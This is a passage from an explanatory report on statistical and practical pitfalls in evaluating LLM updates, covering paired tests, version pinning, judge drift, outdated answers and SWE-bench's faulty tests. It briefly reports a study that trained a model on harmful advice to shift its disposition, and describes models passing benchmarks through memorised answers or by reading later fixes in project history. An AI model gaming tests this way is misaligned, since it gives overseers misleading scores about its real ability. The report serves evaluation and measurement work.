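Here C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 24, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. If the update had made no overall difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program for comparing evaluation results, uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 changed cases and an approximation for more.

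A team that looked only at the totals might treat the two runs as independent samples of 200. The pooled pass rate is 348/400 = 0.87, and the usual test gives

z = 0.06 / √(0.87 × 0.13 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.78,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. With the customary threshold of 0.05, the team would put the fall down to chance. This test is weaker because it allows for the possibility that one model happened to get harder cases, when in fact both got the same ones.

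An auditor who receives only the two total scores cannot run the paired test, and so cannot check whether the difference is significant. If the new version passes 12 fewer cases than the old one, the p-value is about 0.0005 if it lost 12 cases and gained none, but about 0.10 if it lost 28 and gained 16.

The paired data give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points for the fall, so the new model is probably worse, but the fall could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

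McNemar's test compares only the number of cases lost with the number gained. If an update lost 18 cases and gained 18, the score would not change and the p-value would be 1, even if one of the lost cases was a suspected break-in. The result also would not show that the two models are equally good on average, because it is compatible with a true fall of almost 6 points. To claim that a new version is no worse, a team needs a non-inferiority test, with the largest acceptable loss set in advance.

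Testing many categories separately makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent categories and a threshold of 0.05 for each, a harmless update has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Holm's method compensates by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to the published MMLU scores of nine models, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Only total scores were available, which ruled out a paired analysis that might have confirmed more of the gaps.

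### Running the same model twice

The simplest way to measure noise is to run the same model several times and compare the scores. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 150 GSM8K problems with the same prompt, settings and provider. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and in ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs they differed by at least 3 points. A release gate that blocked any fall of 3 points or more would often have stopped a model that had not changed. A paired test on the individual problems flagged none of the 45 pairs.

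Arnob used a temperature of 0.7 for these runs. At temperature 0, five runs differed by at most one problem. However, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. If the product runs at 0.7, a test at 0 measures a different configuration.

Running each case several times and averaging the results is better than running it once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the set being only a sample of possible questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise. For a team with a golden set of 200 support tickets, only prediction noise matters when checking whether the model still handles those tickets, but both kinds matter when judging how it handles support tickets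 in general.

Pairing and repeats work well together. Wang calculated how large a difference between two typical models has to be to reach significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, one run | 11 points |
| Independent samples, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
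| Paired, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

Arnob estimates that five repeats would reduce the smallest reliably detectable change on the 150 problems from 8.15 points to 3.6. This is probably optimistic for a real update, because the estimate comes from comparing a model with itself, where all the noise is prediction noise. Two different models also differ in which questions they tend to get wrong, and repeats do not remove that variation.

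Repeated runs also help with individual cases. A case that passes half the time under both versions will look like a regression in a quarter of single-run comparisons. A case that passes ten out of ten runs under the old version and two out of ten under the new one has almost certainly got worse.

Wang's data also give a quick way to plan the size of a set. With one run per case, the variance of the paired difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of d at the 0.05 threshold, a team therefore needs about

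n = 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

cases, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the usual factor for that threshold and chance of detection. At a pass rate of 90%, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 280 cases and a 2-point fall about 1,800. Independent samples would need twice as many cases for each version, about 560 for the 5-point fall, which is in line with Commey's estimate of 400 to 600.

### What zero failures permits

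A perfect score has a margin of error too. Suppose the new model passes all 200 cases. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1.5%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1.5%, a product that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 150 failures daily.

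When no case fails, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. A team would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to get the limit down to 0.1%. For 200 cases, statistical software may report 1.8% instead of 1.5% because it usually calculates a two-sided interval. The limit is very loose for a few runs of one prompt, as in the tests by Chishti and colleagues. A prompt that passes all five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time.

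The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the team drew them from real use. If the 200 cases are 40 questions in five phrasings each, and the phrasings tend to pass or fail together, the limit is closer to 7%. Kaplan (2026) avoids this error in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by treating six paraphrases of a question as one unit. Running 20 cases ten times each does not produce 200 independent cases either.

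### Pinned versions

These comparisons are only useful if the team knows which model it tested. Suppliers often offer both an alias, which they can point at newer models, and a pinned version, which is supposed to stay the same. For example, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a pinned version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends always using the pinned version.

The model behind an alias can change many times. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A model name without a date may be either an alias or a pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version, because the company changed its naming system in between.

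The system around a pinned model can still change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a pinned name, but says that changes to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" code with its responses so that developers can notice changes in its backend. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint over two months. None of the six model names they followed had a stable fingerprint, including the dated ones. A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the answers changed, but it does show that a dated name does not identify the whole system.

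Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model suppliers and found that none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one in the published safety tests. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented versions that customers could pin. Suppliers could technically do better. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps old versions available.

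Because of these hidden changes, a team should rerun the old model on the same day as the new one instead of using a baseline from months ago. If the old model's score differs from its earlier baseline by more than repeated runs would explain, something other than the update has changed.

The team also has to keep the settings fixed, especially how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model acted in its own interest or complied with harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced the change deliberately in one small model, so ordinary updates may not behave this way. But a team that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off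 to save money would be relying on a score measured on a different configuration.

### When the old model disappears

A pinned version lasts only as long as the supplier offers it. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models on 14 January 2027. It gave customers six months' notice for GPT-5 and three for the others. It recommends replacing them with models from the GPT-6 generation, so a team that has skipped the updates in between faces all the changes at once. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an operator can roll back its own components but not the supplier's model.

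Developers do not always delete the models they retire. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but not to keeping them available to customers. Another host may offer a model for longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its service in April 2026, but according to Abraham and Bucknall, Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. Hosts can use different content filters or numerical precision, so a team that plans to switch to another host should compare it with the original service while both are running. With an open model, the team can keep a copy of the weights.

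Once the old model is no longer available, the team can still compare its stored outputs with the new model's, case by case, using McNemar's test. But the team cannot run the old model on new cases, and if it stored only one run, it cannot tell which of the old model's passes were due to chance.

The team should therefore run the old model several times on the full set, including the hidden cases, before the shutdown date. It should also collect the old model's answers to a large sample of recent requests while the model is still available. People can add labels later. The team should keep these records on its own systems, because the supplier's evaluation tools can be shut down too. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and interface.

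## When facts, user questions or grading standards change

A golden set score can mean less each year even if the team pins every version and keeps every old output. The cases stay the same, but correct answers change, users start asking different questions, or graders apply a different standard.

### Answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a public question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. The answer is now India, so a model with up-to-date knowledge loses a point. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and estimates how common outdated answers are in five public sets.

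They first had to find the time-sensitive questions, those with a verifiable answer that can change over time. The language model Qwen 2.5 14B classified each question three times, and they used the majority label. On 150 questions that people also labelled, the model found every time-sensitive one and classified 90% correctly overall.

A second program then searched the web for current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first. If Wikipedia did not settle the question, the program split it into smaller ones and ran up to 15 Google searches, and a language model wrote an answer from the results. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of a sample of 105 answers, so some of the apparent changes are probably search errors. The program may also have missed real changes, because its instructions allowed it to accept information that was not the most recent.

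The study uses three measures. Let N be the number of time-sensitive questions in a set. For each question, g is the set's answer, c is the current answer from the search, and m is the model's answer.

Dataset drift score = (questions where g ≠ c) / N

Evaluation misleading rate = (questions where m = c but m ≠ g) / N

Temporal alignment gap = (questions where m = c) / N − (questions where m = g) / N

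The drift score measures how outdated the set has become. The misleading rate is how often a model loses a point for giving a current answer. The alignment gap is positive when a model scores better against current answers than against the set's own answers.

| Set | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Published drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37.05% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% of 3,270 | 63.78% |
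| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% of 7,830 | 24.19% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% of 817 | 36.88% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28.26% |

TriviaQA's 37% is a share of its time-sensitive questions only. Across all 11,313 questions, about 93 answers are outdated, or 0.8%. A company's golden set could easily have a higher share, since prices, policies and product features change more often than most trivia.

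The published drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions conflict with the study's other results. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o-mini matched 77.8% of the current answers and 73.3% of the set's original answers. It matched only the current answer on 17.1% of questions (its misleading rate), so it matched both answers on 60.7%. The current and original answers must therefore agree on at least 60.7% of questions, which caps the drift score at about 39%. The model matched only the original answer on 12.7% of questions, and adding the 17.1% gives a drift score of at least 30%. The same arithmetic gives at least 35% for Natural Questions. Both published scores are identical to Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on current answers, so they are probably copying errors. TriviaQA's score of 37% is consistent with the other results.

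An average score can also hide grading errors, because they partly cancel out. GPT-4o-mini lost a point for a current answer on 17.1% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and gained one for an outdated answer on 12.7%. About 30% of its answers were therefore graded incorrectly, but its score was only 4.4 percentage points too low.

Old documents can have a similar effect. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and when Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o-mini went from favouring current answers by 4.4 points to favouring the original ones by 14.9. This behaviour may be correct for a product that answers from documents. If the team freezes the documents together with the answers, the old answer remains correct for those documents, and the test measures how well the system reads them. If the system searches live documents, the team has to keep the answers current. The run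 record should state whether the documents were frozen or live.

For live documents, the team can give each time-sensitive case a source and a date for the next check. When an answer changes, the team treats it like any other changed label. The old version still matters for audit, because a product that gave March's refund policy in March was right even if the policy changed in September.

### Replacing the questions with every version

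*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that generates new questions from recent news. It tests systems that search a collection of Russian news articles before answering. A program collects articles every day and extracts facts from them, such as who composed the music for a film. It discards facts already in Wikidata, a public database, and a language model turns the rest into questions. The program also removes questions that small models can answer without the articles.

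Each release contains 150 questions of each of four types, ranging from questions about a single fact to questions that combine two. Releases have sequential version numbers, such as 1.10.0 and 1.11.0, and every leaderboard result belongs to one version. The articles and questions come out together, so a later event cannot make an answer wrong for its own version.

Scores from different versions are hard to compare. If a system scores 70% on one version and 74% on the next, it may have improved, or that month's questions may have been easier. The leaderboard's combined view of recent versions does not solve this problem. New questions also introduce new mistakes. Reviewers of the April, May and June versions judged 92% to 96% of the answers correct, but just 76% to 80% of them to be the only possible answer.

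An auditor who knows one project's version numbering can misread another's. In Terminal-Bench, a change in the second number means the old outputs need regrading. In DRAGOn, it means new articles and new questions, so the old outputs can't be used for the new version.

### A different mix of questions

Even when every reference answer is still correct, the score can stop reflecting performance on the questions users now ask, as happened with the help-desk tickets. In an invented example, a company's assistant gets lookups, which need one fact, and multi-step questions, which combine several. Its golden set has 200 cases.

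| Type | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Share of set | Share of live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 120 | 114 | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Multi-step | 80 | 56 | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The score on the set is 170 out of 200, or 85%. Weighted by the shares of live use, the expected accuracy is lower:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

This is called reweighting. Each lookup now counts as half a case (0.30 / 0.60) and each multi-step question as 1.75 cases (0.70 / 0.40). The team does not have to rerun anything if it stored the type and verdict for each case.

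Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 80 cases now carry 70% of the weight. The margin of error at 95% confidence grows from about 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points. A team that expects the new mix to last should add more multi-step cases.

The calculation also assumes that the multi-step questions in the set are about as hard as those users now ask. If users have moved from two-step questions to five-step ones, the 70% is out of date and the real figure is probably below 77.5%.

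Reweighting cannot help with a type of question that is missing from the set, because there is no accuracy figure to weight. Suppose 10% of requests now ask the assistant to fill in a form, and the other 90% have the mix above. Until new cases test form-filling, the assistant's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69.75%, if it fails on every form, to 79.75%, if it never fails.

A team can detect a change in the mix of requests by sorting a random sample of live requests into types each month. With 400 requests, the margin of error for each type's share is at most about 5 percentage points. A growing number of requests that fit no existing type suggests that the set needs new cases. If a model does the sorting, people should check some of its labels, because an update to that model could change how it labels requests, and the team could mistake this for a change in what users want.

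Commey suggests running the same automatic checks on live outputs as on the golden set. This works for checks that need no trusted answer, such as whether the output is in the right format or cites a source. If the live results diverge from those on the golden set, the team has a reason to investigate, though the difference alone does not show the cause.

A team can also measure how similar its test inputs are to live ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares public collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. On a scale based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. The gap is unsurprising because most users do not make harmful requests, and the paper notes that the tests may still resemble real attacks. Such a gap would be more worrying in a golden set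 meant to represent ordinary use. A team could also read the live requests that are least similar to any case in its set.

Matching the mix of live requests is hard because some requests are difficult to grade. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a test set for a company's internal platform, where models call software tools. Its makers matched the set to live traffic by subject, number of available tools, stage of the conversation and number of steps. But they dropped about 28% of the sampled examples because annotators could not agree on the acceptable answers or because the answer was free text that a program could not check. The remaining cases are easier to grade, but free-text requests are underrepresented. Dropbox built its representative sets from the most common queries of its own employees, who may not search for the same things as its customers.

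### People revise their criteria while grading

The grading standard can change even during the first round of labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine industry practitioners and named it "criteria drift". The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and then selects the automatic checks that agree best with those marks. The outputs came from a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

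Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Others were unsure what to do with hashtags. One did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", while another wanted the name without the symbol. One participant twice rejected outputs that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

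This was a small study of one task with 2024 models, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how often. Later researchers have largely accepted the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool built on the idea that people discover their criteria by working through outputs.

There is some disagreement about whether the new criteria are better. Graders may have learned what they need, or they may have adjusted their standards to what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question after finding that some themes became less prominent in people's criteria once they saw outputs. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could have happened for either reason. If the extracted names feed a search index, a few extra words may do no harm, but if they feed a list of companies under investigation, the original rule was probably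 right. The product owner should make the decision because it should depend on how people will use the output.

When a grading criterion changes for any reason, earlier grades are no longer comparable with later ones. A team should therefore grade a trial batch before it finalizes the rules, then regrade the whole batch under the final rules. If a new model's outputs lead the team to add a criterion, it also has to regrade the stored baseline.

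Grading standards can also shift slowly without anyone deciding to change them. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, note that researchers who use people to classify texts have long called this "coder drift". To detect it, a team can mix some previously graded outputs into each new batch and check whether the graders still reach the same verdicts.

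### When the model judge changes

A model judge's scores can change when its supplier updates the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the average score changed by more than chance would explain.

| Old and new judge | Old judge's average compared with human scores | New judge's average compared with human scores | Change |
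|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 |

(Some changes differ by a point because of rounding.)

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its average score fall by 133 points even if its students wrote the same essays. Checking the correlation with human scores would not reveal the problem, because an equal shift in all scores does not change the correlation. In this case the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

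To detect such a change, a team can keep an anchor sample, a fixed set of outputs with human verdicts, and have the current judge regrade it at intervals. The sample has to include the outputs as well as the questions, so that changes to the product don't affect it. If the average score then moves by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge must have changed.

Suppose a product passes 170 of 200 cases in March and 154 in June. Meanwhile, the supplier has updated the judge. The team has 100 anchors, of which people passed 80. The old judge passed 81 and the new one passes 72, turning ten passes into failures and one failure into a pass. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven has a probability of about 1% if neither judge is stricter. The team then has the new judge regrade the stored outputs from March, and 155 pass. The product has therefore lost one case, not 16. (These numbers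 are also invented.)

Regrading the old outputs makes the two runs comparable, but only comparison with human verdicts can show whether the new judge is better. In Sunkavalli's study, the Nova update brought the judge's scores much closer to the human scores, while the update to Sonnet 4.6 moved them further away. This comparison depends on the quality of the human scores, which came from exam-practice websites that did not document their graders.

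Teams need more anchors to detect smaller changes. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays would usually catch four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a subtler change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved most scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated monitoring of a chat assistant, a system with 50 anchors and one regrade after every 20 live outputs detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one regrade after every five outputs, it detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the same setup detected it in 83% of runs.

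Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. Li tried repeating an ordinary significance test after each new anchor result. This raised an alarm in 75% of the chat simulations in which nothing had changed, because each extra test gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. Li's own method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, no matter how often the team checks.

A team that knows a judge has become stricter may be able to correct its scores. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to calculate an adjustment for each version. On average, this removed the false 133-point decline, with an error of up to about 13 points in most cases. The correction was much less reliable for individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passing. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10%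 of all essays and wrongly passed 16%.

Some changes cannot be corrected by adjusting the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested old and new versions of open models as judges of research proposals. The newer Qwen judge gave higher scores on average, and a simple adjustment could correct most of the difference. The newer Gemma judge scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so no single adjustment would work, and the ranking of the proposals changed. A team must then rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Its scores were useless for ranking, so a team should not use it for that task.

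To tell these cases apart, Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on anchors before a new judge is used. The anchors have to resemble the real cases. On the study's 48 anchors, half of which were chosen as sound or flawed examples, the gap in strictness between the new Gemma judge and the old judge was almost three times as large as on the wider collection. The task also matters, since the Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still tell good work from bad when reviewing code.

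An anchor sample also goes out of date when the company changes its grading standard. If the company decides that every answer must cite a source, some of the human verdicts on the anchors are now wrong. People must regrade the anchors before the team can use them to check the judge.

### How often to refresh the set

A team has to update its golden set to avoid testing old facts and questions, but if it changes the set constantly, it cannot tell whether the product has improved. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* recommends using the same prompts in every run and refreshing them when new situations appear in live use, when production failures are missing from the set or when the same prompts keep passing.

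The last of these reasons is the weakest, because cases that have always passed can still reveal a regression. Adding harder cases is therefore safer than removing the easy ones.

A golden set's difficulty can become outdated quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge of Taiwan, used questions chosen so that the models available in August 2026 would score between about 47% and 75%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on its leaderboard were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The set was still useful, however, because it separated strong models from weak ones.

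Adding cases also changes what the score measures. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) therefore freezes each version of a benchmark and restarts its statistical tests from zero after every expansion. A team that showed model A beat model B on version 1 has to show it again on version 2.

A good compromise is to keep a frozen core of questions, rotate the rest, and report the two scores separately. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle documents that conflict with what they have learned, recommends this approach. Rerunning the frozen questions measures change on the same inputs, while new questions cover recent events. A combined score would mix changes in the model with changes in question difficulty.

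For example, a team might keep a core of 150 cases and replace another 50 every three months. Suppose the core score stays at 90% between two quarters, but the rotating score falls from 88% to 78%. The product is probably still as good at its old tasks, but the new questions may be harder, or the latest update may have made the product worse at them. To find out, the team runs the previous version on the new questions. If it also scores 78%, the update is probably not to blame. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a small drop in the rotating score means little. Linking the quarterly scores into one trend would require a bridge run like this each time the questions change.

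*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests programming in obscure languages, has a similar plan. Its maintainers intend to write at least 40 new private problems every six months and, each time, rerun every reported model on the public and private problems together. They will add the new results to the leaderboard with a date and keep the old ones. Rerunning everything is the most reliable way to keep models comparable, but it works only if the old models are still available.

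The core's questions should stay the same, but the team has to correct answers that have gone out of date. When cases leave the rotating part, the team can move the most useful ones into the next major version of the core and give the others to developers for practice.

How often a golden set needs review depends on the product. A set about airline prices may need new answers every day, while one about grammar may last for years. Scheduled reviews are useful because they make someone check the set, but a policy change, a new type of request or an updated judge should also prompt a review. The team should write down these rules in advance. If it can replace cases whenever it likes, it can remove the ones its product fails, and an auditor will see the score rise without knowing why.

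## SWE-bench: wrong reference tests and leaked answers

An answer can be wrong when someone adds it to the set, or go out of date later. The best-documented example of answers that were wrong from the start is SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. OpenAI helped clean it up in 2024, abandoned the cleaned version in February 2026, and withdrew its support for a successor five months later.

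### How a task works

SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has already resolved with a pull request, a proposed change that contains new code and tests for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench grades a model. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but it does not see the tests or the developer's own fix, the "gold patch". The model's edited code must pass two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model has broken anything else.

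This saves the benchmark's makers from writing answers and tests themselves. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject another fix that works just as well. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue says that a function ignores one of its options. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see.

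### The 2024 review

OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test the reviewers. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

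The review removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions, and some tasks had both problems. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from dropping hard tasks.

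The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks had faults, mainly because three people had checked each one, a stricter review than most companies give their golden sets.

### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

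| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too wide: tests check features the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. The task is to fix these diagrams, which ignore type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The developer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing it by name. If a model calls its function `read_type_hint` instead, or adds the code to an existing function, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run. The harness then records a failure even if the diagrams are right.

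A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too broad. The pull request fixed three problems in one function, but the issue describes only one. Models often fix that problem and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share is probably somewhat higher, but unfair tests should be rarer among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

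The 2024 reviewers probably missed these faults because they had to imagine solutions that nobody had written yet. They had the gold patch in front of them, so `get_annotation` may have looked like an obvious name. The problem is much easier to see when a working solution fails with an import error.

### Answers in the training data

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June, according to R&D World (2026). If the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. A model can sometimes guess what a test requires from the way the rest of the project is written. It may also have seen the answer in training, which is called contamination.

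OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so a model judge checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but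 not how much it raises scores.

It also does not show that anyone deliberately trained a model on SWE-bench. These projects are popular, and a model trained on a lot of text about Django may well have learned what is in its release notes.

Leaked knowledge helps most on badly specified tasks. If the issue is clear, a capable model can work out the fix without having seen it. But if a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation` and the issue doesn't mention that name, the model can't work it out through programming skill alone.

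Suppose a set has 80 clear tasks and 20 that depend on a name the task doesn't state. Two models each solve 72 of the clear tasks. The first was not trained on the projects and fails the other 20, while the second solves 15 of them by reproducing memorized names. They score 72% and 87%, although they are equally good at programming. When the best models solve nearly all the clear tasks, most of the remaining difference between their scores may come from memorization.

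Agents can also find answers during the test, which removing the benchmark from training data would not prevent. Their copy of the project may include its later history, which contains the developer's fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch's version deletes this history and blocks internet access.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Neither of OpenAI's reviews of Verified was well suited to finding lenient tests, which raise scores rather than lower them as unfair tests do. In 2024, reviewers rated whether valid solutions would fail the tests, and could note other problems in a comment box. The 2026 audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

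In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong fixes that pass the existing tests. They used a language model to write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. They also had it write wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then new tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 passing fixes for Verified, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

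In one Django task, the code has to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' fixes did not, but they passed the original test because its password was already text. They fail the new test, which uses a number as the password.

This test may be unfair, because the issue asks for a change in how the code passes the password and may not make it obvious that numeric passwords matter. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended on details of the gold patch, but some of the 2,184 rejections could still be unfair. Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing fixes for those tasks were wrong.

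Some of these errors are easy to catch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores were inflated because the benchmark ran only the test files that the pull request had changed. It recommends running all the project's tests by default, except those that only check things like code style.

### A successor with similar faults

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch for its public dashboard and explains why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

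The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back to detect overfitting, and 276 come from startups' private code. To reduce contamination, its makers took the public and held-back tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which they expected to deter AI companies from training on the code.

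They also tried to make the tests fairer by having people add written requirements to each task and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expected. With these additions, the pylint task would have mentioned `get_annotation`. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them.

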